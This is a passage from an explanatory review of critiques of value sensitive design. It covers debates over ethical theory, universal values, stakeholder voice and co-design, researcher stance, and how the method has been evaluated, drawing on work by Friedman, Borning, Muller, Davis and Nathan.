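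Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that designers should commit to a mid-level theory, one more specific than consequentialism or deontology but more general than a verdict on a single case. One example is the principles of medical ethics, such as doing no harm, which doctors can agree on while disagreeing about their foundations. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on Jacobs and Huldtgren, and on Manders-Huits, in criticizing designers for following stakeholders' values without asking whether they should. But as *Ethics and Values in Design* points out, Jacobs and Huldtgren did not advance a particular theory, so the designer still has to choose one.

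In *Refining Value Sensitive Design* (2020), Alessandra Cenci and Dylan Cawthorne of the University of Southern Denmark objected to fixing the values in advance, because designers or funders would then be choosing on other people's behalf. They preferred a procedure based on Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach. As many stakeholders as possible would debate their values in public and examine one another's reasons to reach a shared ranking. They thought such a ranking could be objective enough for engineering and still reflect local circumstances.

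Cenci and Cawthorne's case was a drone that the humanitarian organisation WeRobotics flew in the Peruvian Amazon, carrying medical supplies and blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. They worked out which values had guided the original design, then redesigned the drone using value sensitive design. But they used the case only as a starting point for their theoretical argument, so it is not evidence that villagers, medics and funders would agree on how to rank the values. Their procedure also rests on moral premises, including that people's autonomy matters and that stakeholders deserve a say. These premises are good, but some stakeholders may not share them.

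### The first hard problem

Friedman and Hendry call moral disagreement one of two "hard problems" for value sensitive design. They cite the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who sorts debates about justice into those about welfare, freedom and virtue. They add that some non-Western traditions put harmony or community first. They don't expect anyone to resolve these debates soon, and they don't want designers to wait until someone does. The method therefore "resists overarching normative directives", although a project may adopt an ethical theory, as van Wynsberghe's did.

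Friedman and Hendry also revised the definition of a value. The 2006 wording covered anything that people consider important in life. The new one is just as broad but adds "a focus on ethics and morality", an emphasis that the developers had previously stated alongside the definition. It still gives designers no test for recognising a moral value. Friedman and Hendry leave that to each project, whose members might draw on Buddhism, care ethics or consequentialism. They consider this an appropriate balance, given that other critics complain that the method already assumes too much universality.

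Manders-Huits had anticipated this reply. She mentioned in her article that the developers might be leaving each project to settle the final meaning of each value, an idea she got from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, but she still found their account too vague.

The reply mostly leaves her problem for each project to solve. Disagreement among philosophers is a good reason not to impose one theory on every designer, but it doesn't justify letting a team work without any. A team that names no theory will still rank some values above others, either without explaining why or by leaving the ranking to a procedure like value dams and flows.

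Yet Manders-Huits did not name a theory either, so her remedy also leaves the choice to each project. She would require a team to state and defend its ethical basis, while the developers only allow it. They could adopt her requirement without choosing between Kant and Mill. They already ask teams to distinguish the values a project explicitly supports from those of its designers and stakeholders, and a team would only have to add why the project supports the values it does. They have not made this a requirement, and in 2026 *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* still described the method as following no specific ethical theory.

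## Universal values, participation and whose voice is reported

Some critics want the Lab to commit to an ethical theory, while others think it had already committed to too much by claiming that some values are universal. Borning, who helped write that claim, later joined the second group. The claim was narrower than the argument about it might suggest.

In their 2003 handbook chapter, Friedman and Kahn argued that two values, human welfare and the ownership of property, are universal. They accepted that other values vary between cultures, and that some cultures favour cooperation where others favour competition. A system that involves such varying values, they wrote, may suit only one culture unless its designers make an extra effort to build in some adaptability.

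In a 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues listed universal values among eight features that distinguish the method. They held that people everywhere share certain values but express them very differently. They gave the example of the igloo, which has no separate rooms but where Inuit conventions give people some privacy. They added that cultures look more alike the more abstractly one describes a value. They presented this as an empirical claim about some values, citing psychological research by Kahn and by Turiel. Davis and Nathan later took the chapter to mean that anyone using the method must believe in universal values. The chapter doesn't go that far, but it invites this reading by listing the claim among the method's defining features.

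The evidence for universality is stronger for welfare than for privacy or property. Researchers in Turiel's tradition have found that children in many countries think hitting is wrong even if no rule forbids it, but think that rules about dress could be changed. The point about abstraction also has a weakness, because almost any difference between cultures disappears if one describes it abstractly enough. For example, a designer could know that the Inuit value privacy and still not know how to build a house for them.

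Calling a value "universal" can also mean either that every culture holds it or that it protects everybody, including people whose culture doesn't hold it. Fieldwork could refute the first kind of claim but not the second, since slave owners' indifference to the freedom of slaves was no argument against that freedom. The 2006 claim was of the first kind. David Saab contradicted it in 2008, treating privacy and autonomy as values of individualist cultures and group cohesion as a value of collectivist ones. He acknowledged that his account needed more empirical testing.

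### Borning and Muller's four proposals

Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, argued that the method overclaimed and that this discouraged people from using it. Their main worry about universal values was that believing in them has sometimes led one group to think itself "the keeper of those values" and to impose them on others, with tragic results. They didn't think evidence removes this danger, because people have often used "scientific" grounds to justify abusing those with less power. They cite, among other works, a study of racial purity laws in the United States and Nazi Germany and another of eugenic sterilisation.

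Their first proposal was therefore that the method should take no side. Researchers could believe in universal values, or think all values relative to a culture, and would defend their position in the context of a particular project. This pluralism changes little in practice, since none of the three investigations depends on whether values are universal. It does, however, remove the attention to universal values that had been praised by another critic, Albrechtslund, who feared that people could use the method for evil ends. A team can still refuse to support a cruel value, but it has to supply the argument itself.

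Borning and Muller's second proposal was to tell readers who had written a list of values. In this case, the writers were Western, upper-middle-class academics. Borning and Muller still thought such lists useful, especially to teams with little time, and believed they could make designers less likely to overlook something.

They also wanted participants to have a stronger voice in publications. A researcher who summarises an interview can easily report her own values as the participant's without noticing. Researchers in human-computer interaction usually address this by quoting participants extensively, so that readers can compare the words with the interpretation. This is only a partial check, because the researcher still chooses the quotations.

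The last proposal was that researchers should make their own position clear. Too many papers used a disembodied "we", so readers couldn't tell who was making a claim or whether the team had anything in common with the people it studied. Someone reading about homeless young people might reasonably want to know whether any of the researchers had been homeless, and whether the researchers and the young people saw the situation differently. This proposal is the easiest to adopt and to adopt badly, because readers can use a paragraph on the team's backgrounds to see where to look for bias, but the paragraph does nothing to reduce it.

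### Arab couples at a distance

These proposals can be applied to a study published the year before. In *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011) examined how 11 Arab people used technology in long-distance romantic relationships. The researchers used ethnography partly to see their own values as unfamiliar, and drew their themes from what they observed.

Much of what Alsheikh and colleagues found resembled earlier findings about long-distance intimacy in the West. The differences related to expectations of men and women in Arabic culture. Participants used technology to act out conventional roles, which the researchers connected with Islamic values of supporting and protecting women. They interpreted the material using several theories, including Islamic feminist ones. An earlier workshop paper on the same research, *Understanding online communication through Arab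 eyes* (Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh, 2010), contrasts the Western values built into the technology with the Arabic values that shaped how couples used and adapted it.

Suppose a man expects his fiancée to tell him whenever she goes out, and she regards this as care. A designer with the Lab's list might record a threat to her autonomy and privacy. Another designer, anxious not to impose Western values, might build a feature that reports her movements to him. Both would have decided too quickly. Islamic feminism offers ways to question the roles of men and women from within the tradition, so the designer doesn't have to choose between her own values and the prevailing custom.

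A study of eleven people cannot settle whether any value is universal, and these results are compatible with either view. Someone who believes in universal values could call protection a form of human welfare and point to what the couples had in common with Western couples. The study better supports the practical complaint that an abstract value gives a designer little guidance about a particular relationship. Alsheikh and colleagues also pointed out that a team is less likely to support its own values by default if it names the values it means to support.

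Another project from 2011 is more direct evidence for pluralism. Aditya Johri and Sumita Nair applied value sensitive design to an electronic government project in India but rejected its position on universal values. The method was usable without that position, though they found practice in the field less clear-cut than the framework. Some values emerged only in context, some contradictions between values remained unresolved, and intermediaries played a part in people's access to the technology.

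### Co-design and power

Borning and Muller wanted stakeholders to have more influence on projects as well as on the papers about them. They recommended that teams consider committing explicitly to sharing power and to co-design, in which stakeholders design alongside the researchers. They pointed out that participatory design had spread far beyond the workplace, so the Lab could no longer distinguish its own method by saying that participatory design was about workers and their jobs.

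Researchers close to the Lab had already tried some of this. Borning had worked on GoBraille, an application that helps blind and deaf-blind passengers find bus stops and identify their buses. The team interviewed passengers and surveyed bus drivers. When the team realised how little it understood about deaf-blind people, it designed a version together with a deaf-blind passenger. In UrbanSim, community organisations presented groups of indicators that reflected their own perspectives and recommended others for the developers to add.

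In 2013 Daisy Yoo and colleagues at the Lab published a co-design method, the value sensitive action-reflection model. Participants make a design, then respond to prompts that lead them to reflect on and revise it. Some prompts come from the designers and others from stakeholders. In the project on phones for homeless young people, the Envisioning Card was a designer's prompt, and the scenario by a homeless young person was a stakeholder's.

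Friedman included the model in a list of the Lab's methods in May 2012, in a talk at the same conference where Borning and Muller presented their paper. The Lab was evidently moving towards co-design before their criticism appeared in print, so the model may not have been a reply to them, although it looks like one.

Co-design also gives people less power than the word may suggest. A participant who can redraw a phone application may have no say over the budget, the choice of problem or whether anyone builds the result. Delft Design for Values (2024) raised a related worry that people who initiate development projects sometimes assume a community doesn't know how to live healthily. Involving users through value sensitive design may help, but it doesn't guarantee that designers will take users' knowledge seriously. Designers also have to recognise the power they hold.

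Friedman and Hendry concede that the method "has not explicitly addressed" differences in power among stakeholders. They think recognising indirect stakeholders helps weaker groups to some extent, but leave open whether the method needs new concepts for dealing with power and what it could borrow from participatory design.

### Davis and Nathan's four commitments

Davis and Nathan reviewed work influenced by value sensitive design, mostly from 2007 to 2012. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, then databases in information and library science, but did not try to cover everything. Friedman had suggested that they write the review, and Davis or Nathan had co-written many of the articles they assessed. They disclosed their history with the Lab, much as Borning and Muller had asked researchers to do.

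Davis and Nathan sorted the criticisms under four headings: universal values; ethical commitments; stakeholder participation and the emergence of values; and voice. They also grouped other researchers' work by whether it only shared the method's concerns, applied the method as the Lab described it, or criticised or extended it. They thought the critiques were some of the most stimulating work of the period.

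They were less comfortable about who owned the method. The work that people cited as representative was typically written or co-written by Friedman or another member of the Lab, "suggesting a proprietary relationship" between the Lab and the method. They found no project published before 2006 without close links to the developers. They also couldn't find explicit descriptions of all 14 methods that Friedman had claimed in her 2012 talk, although the Lab's 2017 survey later supplied them. If almost all the good examples come from the people who invented a method, outsiders can't easily tell whether the method works or its inventors are simply skilled.

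After Borning and Muller's talk in 2012, Le Dantec asked whether the field needed a branded approach, since every designer ought to be thinking about values. Davis and Nathan agreed that every designer should, but thought the field was still far from that ideal. They also thought a label helped researchers find and discuss one another's work. They compared the label to "user-centred design", a term that stayed useful after most researchers had accepted the idea.

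They then reduced the eight features of 2006 to four core commitments:

- A proactive stance, which means looking for ethical problems before they occur and influencing a design from early on.
- An interactional perspective, on which a technology's features and the people using it together determine its effect on values.
- Attention to direct and indirect stakeholders.
- The tripartite methodology of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

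Of the four features they dropped, they considered three helpful but neither unique nor essential: the method's reach beyond the workplace, its wide range of values and its distinction between usability and ethical values. They dropped the fourth, universal values, because it was contested.

Davis and Nathan agreed that the method can accommodate different views about universal values, but they asked researchers to state their own view when it affects the work. They thought it was most likely to do so when a team designs across cultures, for worldwide use, or for uses far beyond the one intended. This is a sensible limit on Borning and Muller's proposal, because the designers of a booking system for one clinic can probably ignore a question that the designers of a messaging service for a hundred countries must address.

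They disagreed with Borning and Muller about whether a project can begin with any kind of investigation. They argued that it is hard to interview people without first having a reason to choose them. Borning and Muller had themselves noticed that Le Dantec's fieldwork began with a conceptual decision that homeless people were a group worth studying.

### The Lab's answer on ownership and universal values

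Friedman and Hendry answered the criticism about ownership partly by pointing to changes in how the method's name is written. It was first "Value-Sensitive Design", then dropped the hyphen, and later the capital letters. They explain that capitals had suggested "a brand for a particular set of people's work", and that lower case reflects the method's wider use, as with participatory design. A new spelling doesn't itself reduce anyone's control over a method, but use had spread. Their Google Scholar searches found 460 new works containing the phrase in 2010 and 935 in 2016, far more than one laboratory could write. Complete projects were rarer, and Friedman or Borning had co-written about half of those that Winkler and Spiekermann found.

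They also report that papers now often include a section on "researcher stance", and they credit this to Borning and Muller's recommendation. One of their examples, a paper on mobile phones for homeless young people, came out in 2011, so at least some of the Lab's researchers had begun doing this before the recommendation.

Friedman and Hendry write that value sensitive design "does not articulate a definitive answer" on universal values, which is close to the pluralism that Borning and Muller proposed. But in the next sentence, Friedman and Hendry add that its theory nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, which they call "values of a universal nature".

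They support this with an idealised account of a project, in which a team that follows the method's steps considers dignity and justice even if nobody told it to. This may often happen in real projects, but the account isn't evidence of how often it does.

The two statements are consistent if "universal" is meant in the second sense, that everyone's dignity counts whatever their culture thinks. They are harder to reconcile if it means that every culture holds these values, which was the kind of claim the developers made in 2006. Friedman and Hendry don't say which they mean. They no longer ask users of the method to agree with them about universal values, but they still take a position of their own, which Albrechtslund would presumably welcome.

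### Robustness and proof by building

In the same book, Friedman and Hendry assess the method against four criteria. Comprehensiveness is the range of values, technologies and people the method can handle, and durability is how well it has held up over time. Extensibility is whether researchers can add to it without breaking its core, and actionability is how readily designers, engineers and teachers can use it. They judge the method robust overall and report no "obvious fatal flaws".

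The developers of value sensitive design acknowledge gaps in the evidence. Most projects took place in the United States and Europe, and the developers know little about how companies use the method because companies keep their design practices private. They also wonder how its even-handed and largely individualistic treatment of stakeholders would work in hierarchical or communal societies. This question goes deeper than whether privacy belongs on a list of values. If a village expects its elders to speak for it, a team that interviews every villager separately has already favored individual views over the village's custom. A flaw in the core of the method would be most likely to appear in such societies, where researchers have seldom tried it.

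Whether value sensitive design has withstood its critics also depends on what one counts as its core. Universal values were among its defining features in 2006 but are not among the theoretical commitments in the 2019 book. The developers can fairly call this a refinement, but a method compatible with any ethical theory, any starting point and any view of universal values has few claims left that critics could refute.

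The developers' main argument for value sensitive design has always been what they built with it. Friedman and Hendry call this "proof-of-concept". It was meant to make sceptics respond to a working artefact as well as a paper. Around 2000, the developers also decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or group of people, hoping that variety would show them what they were overlooking.

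A built example can prove that something is possible. The redesigned Mozilla proved that a browser could tell users about each cookie as it arrived. But it doesn't show that people made better choices with it, or that the same engineers would have built something worse without value sensitive design.

Evidence for that would have to come from comparisons, and the nearest thing to one is Davis's 2009 account of two systems for sharing knowledge within an organisation. The designers of BlueReach, who did not use value sensitive design, expected people to share what they knew in order to improve their reputations. The CodeCOOP team, which did use it, also considered that people might look foolish for asking silly questions, and addressed this before building the system. The BlueReach researchers discovered the same fear only after a disappointing launch, when they studied why people weren't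 using the system. Usage data on 5,965 visitors and interviews with 18 people suggest that CodeCOOP succeeded. The method probably helped, since CodeCOOP's team looked early for harms that BlueReach's team missed. But the systems and organisations were different, and CodeCOOP's team had also worked with management on performance incentives, which could account for some of the difference in results.

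At the 2016 workshop in Leiden, 41 researchers spent five days planning the method's next decade, and Borning and Nathan were among those chosen to lead conversations. The Lab had drafted eight "grand challenges" the year before. The workshop also produced eight, which its organisers published in 2021. These include accounting for power and evaluating value sensitive design. Researchers could begin that evaluation by giving several teams the same brief, having only some of them use the method, and asking the people affected to judge the results.
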